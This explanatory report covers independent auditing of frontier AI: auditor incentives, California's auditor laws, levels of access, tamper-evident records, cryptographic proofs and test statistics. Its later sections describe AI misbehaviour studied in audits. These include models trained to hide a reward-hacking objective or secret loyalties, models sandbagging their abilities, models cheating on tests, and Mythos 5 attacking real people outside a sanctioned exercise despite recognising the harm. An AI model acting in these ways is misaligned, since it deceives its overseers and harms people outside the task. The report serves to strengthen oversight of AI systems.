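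### Enron and the audit oversight board

The collapse of the American energy company Enron in 2001 revealed that its auditors had overlooked its dubious accounts. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compare this with the rating agencies that gave top marks to their clients' poor investments before the financial crisis. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms and gave up auditing public companies after the scandal. It had a great deal to lose, but that was evidently not enough to make it strict.

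Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Duflo and colleagues describe the board as a private, nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. The act also restricts what other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit, because a firm that earns consulting fees from a client has more to lose by upsetting it. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

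The act made bad audits more likely to be discovered and raised the penalty for them, but it still let companies pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They also noted that a few large audit firms with reputations to protect should be more careful than many small ones, but that even very concentrated markets in the United States had not kept reporting reliable without oversight. A shortlist of respected AI evaluators would therefore still need a supervisor. An AI oversight board modelled on the American one could examine auditors' working papers and remove firms that had overlooked faults, without first persuading developers to give up their choice of auditor.

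### Government, private or mixed

Government auditors do not depend on fees from the companies they audit, and the state can compel those companies to cooperate. They can also use classified information about weapons or foreign hackers, which few private firms are allowed to see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regime for frontier AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. A private auditor has no such power unless a law attaches consequences to its opinion.

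The main argument for private auditors is that they add capacity. Duflo and colleagues point out that regulators often lack the resources to keep up with a fast-growing industry. In Gujarat, where the state regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, the court turned to private auditors because it thought state inspections had failed. Agencies that oversee AI have far fewer companies to watch, but they compete for staff with developers that can pay much more. Private firms can also specialise and may find it easier to work in several countries.

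Inspectors who work for the state also need someone to check them, because public employment does not guarantee honest work. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Mixed systems let private auditors do most of the work under public control. Under India's 2025 rules, if a private auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails, but the government must record its reasons and a senior official must approve, according to LiveLaw. In the United States, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have a federal centre license private auditors, with the power to suspend or revoke their licences. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large frontier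 developers would have to retain a licensed auditor twice a year, and the centre would review the results and refer problems to the Attorney General. Developers would apparently still choose their auditor from among the licensed firms.

A mixed system looks the most promising for frontier AI. A small public team cannot audit every developer in depth, but it can appoint the auditors, set their fees and repeat a sample of their tests. The Gujarat experiment took these tasks away from the plants and their auditors. The public team would still need enough expertise to notice a poor audit.

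### California's two laws

California has begun to build a mixed but weak system. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in the same week of September 2026. SB 813 creates a title for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for one kind of audit.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an "independent verification organization" (IVO) as an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designation, and develop application requirements and procedures for suspending or withdrawing it. An earlier draft gave much of this work to a seven-member commission.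 The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law instead has the agency convene working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but may not accept terms that make any payment depend on the result. This prevents a company from agreeing to pay only for a good report, but it does not affect the $6 million in future fees from the earlier example, because no contract has to mention them. Each IVO must also report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. The law does not require that report to include findings about particular companies.

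AB 1405 applies more widely. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A researcher who tests a chatbot from outside and publishes the results would probably not need to register.

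To register, an auditor has to describe its services, list its certifications and the laws under which it audits, and submit its standard procedure with the basis for any claims of accuracy. It must then keep the evidence for each audit for at least ten years. The law also sets rules on independence:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such an interest.
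- It may not assess a system or control that it materially designed, developed or operated for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped this, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the company soon after giving it a favourable report. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

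Enforcement starts mainly with complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Removal would be a severe penalty for a firm that depends on covered audits. But the law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registration or to re-check audits afterwards, and few outsiders will see enough of an audit to know they should complain. Registration therefore shows that an auditor has accepted certain duties, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement.

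Neither law makes any developer hire an auditor. Under SB 813, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California, whereas Illinois requires major frontier developers to have outside audits every year. The main attraction for companies in an early draft of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), was a legal presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. If another California law requires an audit of this kind after 2029, the company will have to choose a registered auditor. As of July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had found no enacted California law that required an independent audit of an AI system.

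### Who is qualified to audit

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct for auditors, and the resources for complex audits. The groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they have reason to stress the difficulties. But Davis and colleagues found that the literature is vague about auditors' qualifications, which gives the groups some support.

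The shortage of auditors partly sustains itself. Few people will train for a job that no law requires, and legislators hesitate to require audits when nobody can carry them out. Illinois and the White House accord may end this cycle by creating demand first. But companies with a deadline will hire whoever is available, and later audit firms may copy the habits of the early ones. In its framework, Anthropic asks governments to fund new organisations that want to become evaluators, which would increase supply without waiting for demand.

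The trade groups themselves proposed making auditing a profession, with certified experts, a duty of confidentiality, and legal consequences for misconduct. An auditor who can lose a licence has more to lose from a false report than one who can start again under another name. A duty of confidentiality also removes one of developers' excuses for refusing access, and a licence might protect a junior auditor whose manager wants a softer conclusion.

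The main argument against licensing now is that nobody agrees on what an AI auditor must know. An exam written in 2027 could test methods that are out of date by 2029. It would also favour large accounting firms, which are used to such requirements, over small teams skilled at breaking models. Strict licensing could also exclude outsiders who have found serious faults. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and that ordinary users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces.

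Professional status also does less to keep auditors honest than its supporters suggest. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates and could be struck off, yet they still reported 29% of readings falsely. Licensing didn't prevent the audit failures at Enron either, although accounting is one of the oldest licensed professions in business. A sensible compromise would be to license the lead auditor who signs the report, let that person hire unlicensed specialists, and put more effort into re-checking audits than into examining applicants.

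### When AI models do the auditing

AI models could ease the shortage by reading logs, writing test cases and grading answers. But the best models come from the same few developers that are being audited, so an auditor who uses them may become dependent on the company under audit in a new way.

In the medical assistant example, three emergency doctors decide which test cases are real emergencies. This is slow and expensive, so suppose the auditor replaces them with a language model as the grader. If the assistant runs on the same model, and that model does not recognise an unusual description of a heart attack, the assistant fails to send the user to hospital and the grader marks the case as no emergency. The results then don't show the miss, even though nobody lied. Using a model from another developer would reduce the problem but might not remove it, because models trained on similar data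 can make similar mistakes.

Who controls the grader also matters. If the auditor runs it through the auditee's own service, the company may be able to see the test cases, work out what the auditor is looking for, or change the model during the audit. Using a competitor's service may expose the auditee's secrets to a rival that would benefit from a bad result. The auditor can avoid both problems by running a fixed version of an openly available model on its own computers, though that model will be somewhat weaker.

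California's laws only indirectly address auditors that use a developer's model to judge that developer. AB 1405 bans auditors from auditing their own work, but the ban covers what the auditor built, and the law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation. A firm that used the developer's model would therefore not clearly break the rule. SB 813 comes closer, because the agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An auditor that could not finish its work without the company's model arguably has such a dependence, and the agency could settle this when it publishes its criteria.

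The Gujarat re-checks suggest a way to supervise whatever model the auditor uses. The three doctors could grade a random 20% of the cases without seeing the model's answers. The sample has to include cases the model marked as harmless, because a missed heart attack would be among them.

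## Giving auditors access and reliable records

Even an independent auditor can check only what the company's records and access arrangements allow. To test the claim about the medical assistant, the auditor needs to know that the version under test is the one the public uses, that nobody has edited the results, and that the configuration of 1 March still exists in June. Auditability is how far a system and its records allow an outsider to check claims about it. A company largely determines this when it builds the system, because it can't later recover information the system didn't log.

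### Records an auditor needs

A model can be identified by its cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Any change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) gives a different string. A name such as "version 4.2" is not enough, because the company can attach it to any file. If the company keeps no hashes, an auditor cannot confirm that two test reports describe the same model, or that the company released the model it had tested.

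The hash of the weights does not cover the instructions, filters, search index and settings used with them, so the company has to save those as well. If a patient complains in June about an answer from March, an auditor without the saved configuration cannot recreate the assistant that gave the answer or find out whether a later change fixed the fault. The old model also has to stay available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication requires stable access to a model after newer versions have replaced it.

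A company that reports one missed emergency in 1,000 cases should keep the cases, the grading rules, the settings and the results of every run. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether the company ran the test five times and reported the best result. A rerun will often differ in wording even with the same settings. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving which model produced an output, explains that computer arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how the server groups and orders its calculations, and that one changed word can alter every later one. The auditor should therefore compare miss rates rather than transcripts.

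Training records matter because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Without a record of the training data, an auditor cannot check whether it included the emergency cases or close copies of them, or whether the company left out patients' private messages as promised.

The company should also record who approved each release, when, and which test results they had seen. If the minutes record only that "the team" agreed, the auditor does not know whom to interview and cannot establish whether the person responsible knew about a failed test.

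### Logs that show tampering

These records are weak evidence if the company could have rewritten them before the audit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so editing one entry changes every later hash. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it sends the latest hash to an outside witness, perhaps once a day. If the company then changes an older entry, the log no longer matches the hash the witness holds.

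Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade records by who could have altered them undetected. An AI system's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade. Logs the provider controls rank higher because the AI system cannot change them, although the provider can. Logs with an outside witness rank higher still, but the witness cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. Records that protected hardware produces while the system runs get the top grade, and are much harder to fabricate.

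An intact record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification provider that hashed material from 3,413 public addresses. For 74 of them, its program stopped at exactly its reading limit of 8,388,608 bytes. These hashes are authentic, but they may cover only the first part of the material. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it excluded.

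*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. For certain biometric systems, the logs must also identify the people who verified the results. National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

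The EU AI Act generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, so an auditor who comes once a year may find half of the year's logs gone. Article 12 of the Act also does not require logs to show whether anyone has tampered with them.

### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) did much to shape the current debate about how much of an AI system auditors should be able to see. As far as was publicly known at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly had black-box access, meaning they could enter inputs and see outputs. Some in the industry thought this was enough. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input-output auditing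 as an example.

With black-box access, an auditor can find missed emergencies and estimate how often they occur among typical questions. Casper and colleagues argue that this leaves large gaps in what the auditor can learn. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor finds only the faults that the chosen questions trigger, and would probably miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off). If the assistant refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is safe or a filter stopped it from answering. A company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the assistant to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

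Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next word. Suppose the assistant tells one in 10,000 users with chest pain to go to bed. An auditor who asks the question 1,000 times will probably never see that answer, but can calculate its probability from the next-word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues also include the filters' decisions, which would show whether the model or a filter refused a request. An auditor with grey-box access still cannot search the model's full workings for the cause of a fault.

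White-box access lets auditors see the model's weights and all its internal calculations. They can then compute how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an openly available model and trying the results on the closed ones. Auditors can also train the model further on a few examples, called fine-tuning, to see whether harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed return. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but Charnock and colleagues count a basic form of it as grey-box, so an audit report should list what the auditor could do instead of just naming the type of access.

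White-box access can also give evidence that a fault is absent, which is harder to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If an auditor cannot detect the user's politics anywhere in the model's internal values, this is stronger evidence against the fault than a set of even-handed answers. But the methods for reading those values are still imperfect and may miss information that is there.

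Even with a model's full weights, auditors cannot tell where the training data came from, what the company knew about a fault or which other versions it runs. To find out, they need access to documents, data and staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Researchers who could search widely used training datasets found images of child abuse and other harmful material that others had overlooked. Internal test reports help auditors look for problems where the company did not. However, documents alone do not show how the system behaves, and staff may not follow the procedures in them.

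*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides direct evidence about the system and works for any type of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. An auditor who had read every document but never run the assistant would know little about its answers. However, the evidence is direct only if the auditor tests the version that people use and that version behaves the same way under test as it does in use.

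### Experiments with hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise that compared auditors with different access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the design. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, studying its internals and searching its training data.

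Three of the four investigating teams found the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only query the model and had neither the weights nor the data, so the exercise does not show how much each helped.

The exercise used only one model and only one team failed, so the result could also reflect the teams' skill or luck. The model may also have been a fairly easy target. Its makers had trained it partly on documents describing the behaviour, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way are easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. The exercise also included no models without the behaviour, so it could not show how often auditors would report a problem that wasn't there.

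Sheshadri and colleagues tested access on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with its best tool. That tool had another AI model write many texts for the target model to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals. Tools for reading or changing the internals did worse. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

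These results suggest that having the weights does not automatically make an auditor more effective, but they do not show that black-box access is enough. The agent often used its tools badly, and a skilled human might get more from them. The best black-box tools also bypassed the normal chat format or wrote the start of the model's answer, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. No tool gave the agent the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier exercise.

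Permission to train the model can also be valuable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators examined five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. For the first 160 person-hours, the investigators could question the models and read their internals but not train them, and they classified one of the five correctly. They then had 80 more hours with permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models that were hiding abilities, but it sometimes improved the others as well. This access may therefore be more useful for finding out what a model can do than for finding out whether it was hiding something.

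### What auditors receive in practice

Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators of frontier models still often had only black-box access, little technical information and days instead of weeks to do their work. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In another case, OpenAI told the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but METR would have needed the results themselves to check it.

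The code requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, which describe what the auditor can see, not how certain the conclusion is. Black-box access with basic information might be enough for a minor update. They would add grey-box access and more detailed information when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, and white-box access with comprehensive information when the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation.

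Since 2 August 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this may include the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but the regulation does not give these rights to private auditors hired by companies.

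### Developers' objections and the safeguards

Developers worry about trade secrets, with some reason. Researchers have worked out details of a closed model's design from the word probabilities it returned. An auditor with several clients might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a solution from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" reads the sensitive material in a closed room or on an isolated computer system and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. Developers therefore already face this risk, though each extra person with access adds to it.

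The security objection is more serious, because stolen weights or a list of working attacks could help criminals. A restricted interface could reduce this risk by running the auditor's tests on the company's servers and returning only the results. Alternatively, the auditor could develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real model and data. Casper and colleagues accept that no one has yet worked out how to make an interface both flexible and secure, since some innocent-looking requests could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They want a procedure for settling disputes over such requests.

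Auditors can avoid the limits of an interface by working at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites. A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that lets both sides run a test without seeing each other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

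Measures that protect a company from leaks can compromise the audit. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging everything an auditor opens or runs, to help trace leaks. But if the company can read those logs, it can learn the test questions and prepare for the next audit. The EU regulation lets the Commission order a company to switch off such logging. In private audits, a neutral third party could keep the logs and open them only if there is evidence of a leak.

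Privacy can limit access even when the company is willing to grant it. An auditor checking how the medical assistant responds to real patients may have no legal right to read their conversations. The company could instead run the auditor's grading program on its own servers and return only totals. The auditor would need some assurance that the company had run the program unaltered and on all the conversations.

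Access also takes up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and having one person at the company coordinate the work. Even with these measures, the company may keep changing the model during those 20 days of a longer audit and release something different from what the auditor tested. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can.

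### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. With one, an outside auditor of the medical assistant would not have to take the company's word for which model gave an answer. Solberg's system, Sable, works roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment, which is a hash that fixes the model's weights without containing them.
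2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that every calculation has exactly one correct result.
3. It runs this version on the user's prompt. If the model picks words at random, a number that the company did not choose determines the picks.
4. A program produces a proof that every step, from the committed weights and the prompt to the final word, follows the rules.
5. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check them on an ordinary processor, without the weights. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

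The proof does not show that the answer is correct, that the model is safe, or that other users received answers from the same model. It also does not cover filters or a search index outside the proven calculation. Nor does it show how the company trained the model, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes separate proofs for that. Some cover each step of training, while others cover a single property of it, such as whether the company added noise to protect people's data, as it had promised.

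The conversion to whole numbers also changes the model slightly. In Solberg's tests, the converted model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. An audit of the original therefore doesn't fully apply to the converted model. The auditor has to test the converted model, and the company has to use that version for its customers.

Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. Each token needed its own proof, so a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 18 days. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. Across the models Solberg tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the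 same tokens. The price was 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof was about 135 megabytes and took 19 seconds to check.

Sable suits only models whose weights are already public, since its proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. On one graphics processor, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second in passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only one token of the model's output, and the system does not check random word choices.

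*Beyond Training* (2026), published two months before *Sable*, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged that the proofs needed more research and development. It described existing demonstrations as limited to small models, which is no longer true. Proving every answer would still take more than 40 times the normal computing time, which is far too much for a busy service. The computing time needed for the largest closed models is also hard to estimate, because developers rarely publish the models' sizes.

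MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes committing to all the records first and then checking a random sample, so an auditor does not need a proof of every answer. For example, the medical assistant's company could commit to a log of a month's answers, and the auditor could then pick 300 at random. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, there is a 95% chance that the sample would include at least one of them, and the company could not produce a valid proof for it. At Solberg's figures, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $19 and take less than eight hours on one processor. The check would not cover any answers that the company left out of the log.

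Checking part of a model's calculation could be much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that commits to a model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. A full proof with an older system took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. However, a single check with the faster method could miss a change outside the revealed path.

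### Matching claims to access

An auditor often needs less access to disprove a claim than to confirm it. The middle column gives the least access that could expose a false claim.

| Claim | Least access that could test it | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses fewer than 0.5% of typical emergencies | Inputs and outputs | Rare or deliberately triggered failures |
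| An applicant's sex does not change the ranking | Inputs and outputs, using paired applications | Unequal results among real applicants |
| The model refuses dangerous requests without help from filters | Inputs and outputs of a version with the filters off | Requests the auditor did not think of |
| A given dangerous answer to a given question has a chance below one in a million | Word probabilities | The same advice in other words |
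| Safety training removed a harmful ability and did not just suppress it | Permission to fine-tune the model | Abilities that need better examples or more training to return |
| The model has no hidden objective | Inputs and outputs can expose some; weights and training data improve the odds | An objective that current methods cannot find |
| The training data contained no patient records | Permission to search the data, and records of its sources | Data that the company did not disclose |
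| The company followed its release policy | Decision records and interviews with the people named in them | Decisions that nobody recorded |
| Customers receive the version that the auditor tested | Hashes, saved configurations and access to the live servers, or proofs for a random sample of answers | Answers missing from the log; with proofs alone, changes to the filters |
| The company has no undisclosed training runs | Records of computing use across the whole company | Computers missing from the records |

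## Testing a system and detecting manipulated tests

Even with good access and intact records, an auditor still has to draw a conclusion from the test results, and the field has no settled way of doing this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments in early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The underlying statistical methods are much older, and auditors can borrow them from medicine and manufacturing.

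### From results to a conclusion

The medical assistant fails a test case if it does not tell someone with an emergency to seek emergency care. Some results are hard to classify under this definition. The assistant may advise seeing a doctor tomorrow and add, in the last line, that the user should call an ambulance if the pain gets worse. It may ask a question instead of answering, or the server may time out. An auditor who sees the results before deciding how to count such cases will be tempted to choose whichever rule gives the more convenient total. Graders also make mistakes. If the three doctors overlook one in five misses, the true miss rate is a quarter higher than the rate they report.

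The test cases should resemble what users actually write. A textbook description of a heart attack is easier to recognise than a message from someone whose arm feels odd and who can't stop sweating. The best source is a random sample of real messages, if privacy law allows it. The auditor can include extra cases of rare but serious kinds of emergency and give each one less weight in the total.

Many AI tests fall short of this. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule, miss much of what happens in real use, including users who try to make the system fail. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Evaluators often confuse the two. The figure for the larger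 set is less certain, because a different choice of questions would have given a different score. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the benchmark without clear evidence that it is better at such questions in general. An auditor making a claim about what an assistant does for the public needs the figure for the larger set.

Even if the pass mark is set beforehand, a company that can repeat the test has more chances to pass by luck. An assistant that misses 0.5% of emergencies has only about a 4% chance of passing the 1,000-case test in one attempt. If the company could take the test ten times with fresh cases and submit the best result, the chance would rise to about one in three. The auditor should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

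### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent emergency cases and the assistant handles every one correctly. If the true miss rate were 1%, the assistant would have a 99% chance of handling each case correctly, and the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make this result even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%. This means that if the rate were above 1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would have no misses. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

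When no trial produces a failure, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
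| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one of the trials fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. Even without failures, grading 30,000 cases takes 3,000 hours of doctors' time if three doctors each spend two minutes on a case. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an assistant that receives a million emergencies a year would still miss 100 of them.

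Random testing has almost no chance of finding failures much rarer than that. Auditors need to search for them deliberately, for example by having skilled testers attack the system. These attacks can reveal a rare failure, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Related cases and changing use

The shortcut assumes that the trials are independent, and in AI tests they often are not. An auditor who is short of cases might take 30 emergencies and have a language model write ten versions of each. If the assistant recognises appendicitis in one version, it will probably recognise it in the other nine, so the 300 results contain much less information than 300 separate emergencies would. Statisticians express the similarity as a correlation, where 0 means that versions of the same case are unrelated and 1 means that they always give the same result. The 300 trials are worth roughly this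 many independent ones:

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × correlation)

The 9 is the number of other versions of each case. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to more than 5%. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because all the results are the same, and so has to assume a value or take one from an earlier test in which some cases failed.

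When there are enough data, NIST recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In one comparison, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table puzzles than on the fallacy puzzles, but their performance varied more from one table puzzle to the next. An evaluator would therefore learn more from new table puzzles than from repeats of the old ones.

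Changes in use can make even a well-designed sample out of date. Suppose the assistant misses 0.2% of emergencies described by fluent English speakers and 5% of those described by people still learning English. If learners account for 2% of emergencies, the overall miss rate is about 0.3%. If the app becomes popular with recent immigrants and the learners' share rises to 20%, the rate becomes nearly 1.2%, even though the assistant has not changed. A random sample also gives little information about how the assistant handles deliberate attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random.

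### Whether a test measures what its name says

A precise result can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attacked real people outside the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

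*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's follow-up experiments in simulated copies of the incident. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether continuing the attack would harm a real person, it often answered correctly that it would, but it often attacked anyway when they let it continue the task from the same point. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. An auditor who based a safety score on these models' answers to a questionnaire about harm would not have measured whether they carry out attacks.

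Capability scores can also mislead, because a model can cheat by completing a task in an unintended way, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test environment. A model that cheats on a programming test may score highly without having the skill the score suggests. UK AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating has attempted it.

Scores can also be too high because the model saw the test questions during training, which evaluators call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, a 2025 paper that Ho and colleagues cite, examined standard collections of software bugs and found strong signs of memorisation in an older model but only limited signs in newer ones. An auditor can check for contamination by writing new cases of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. If the medical assistant handled 99.9% of published emergencies correctly but only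 97% of new ones, the published cases would be a poor guide to its performance.

A test can also understate what a model can do if the evaluator asks in the wrong way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well language models can tell tests from real use, gives an example. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well with one model and used them for all the others. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, scores rose by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

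If the ability being tested is dangerous, an error of this kind would make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators therefore need time to try different instructions and tools and, if they have the access, further training. They can never prove that nobody could get the model to do more, so an audit report should state how hard they tried.

### When a developer manipulates the test

The standard comparison for a manipulated test is Volkswagen's emissions software, which American regulators exposed in September 2015. Laboratory tests correctly measured low emissions from the company's diesel cars, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

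An AI developer could mislead an auditor in similar ways. It might submit a different version from the one customers use, tune the system to tests it knows about, or choose data on which the system does well. Some of this can happen without intent to deceive. A team may consider it ordinary engineering to improve its system using last year's test cases, but this year's score will still be too high. To limit the developer's influence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming those the developer chose.

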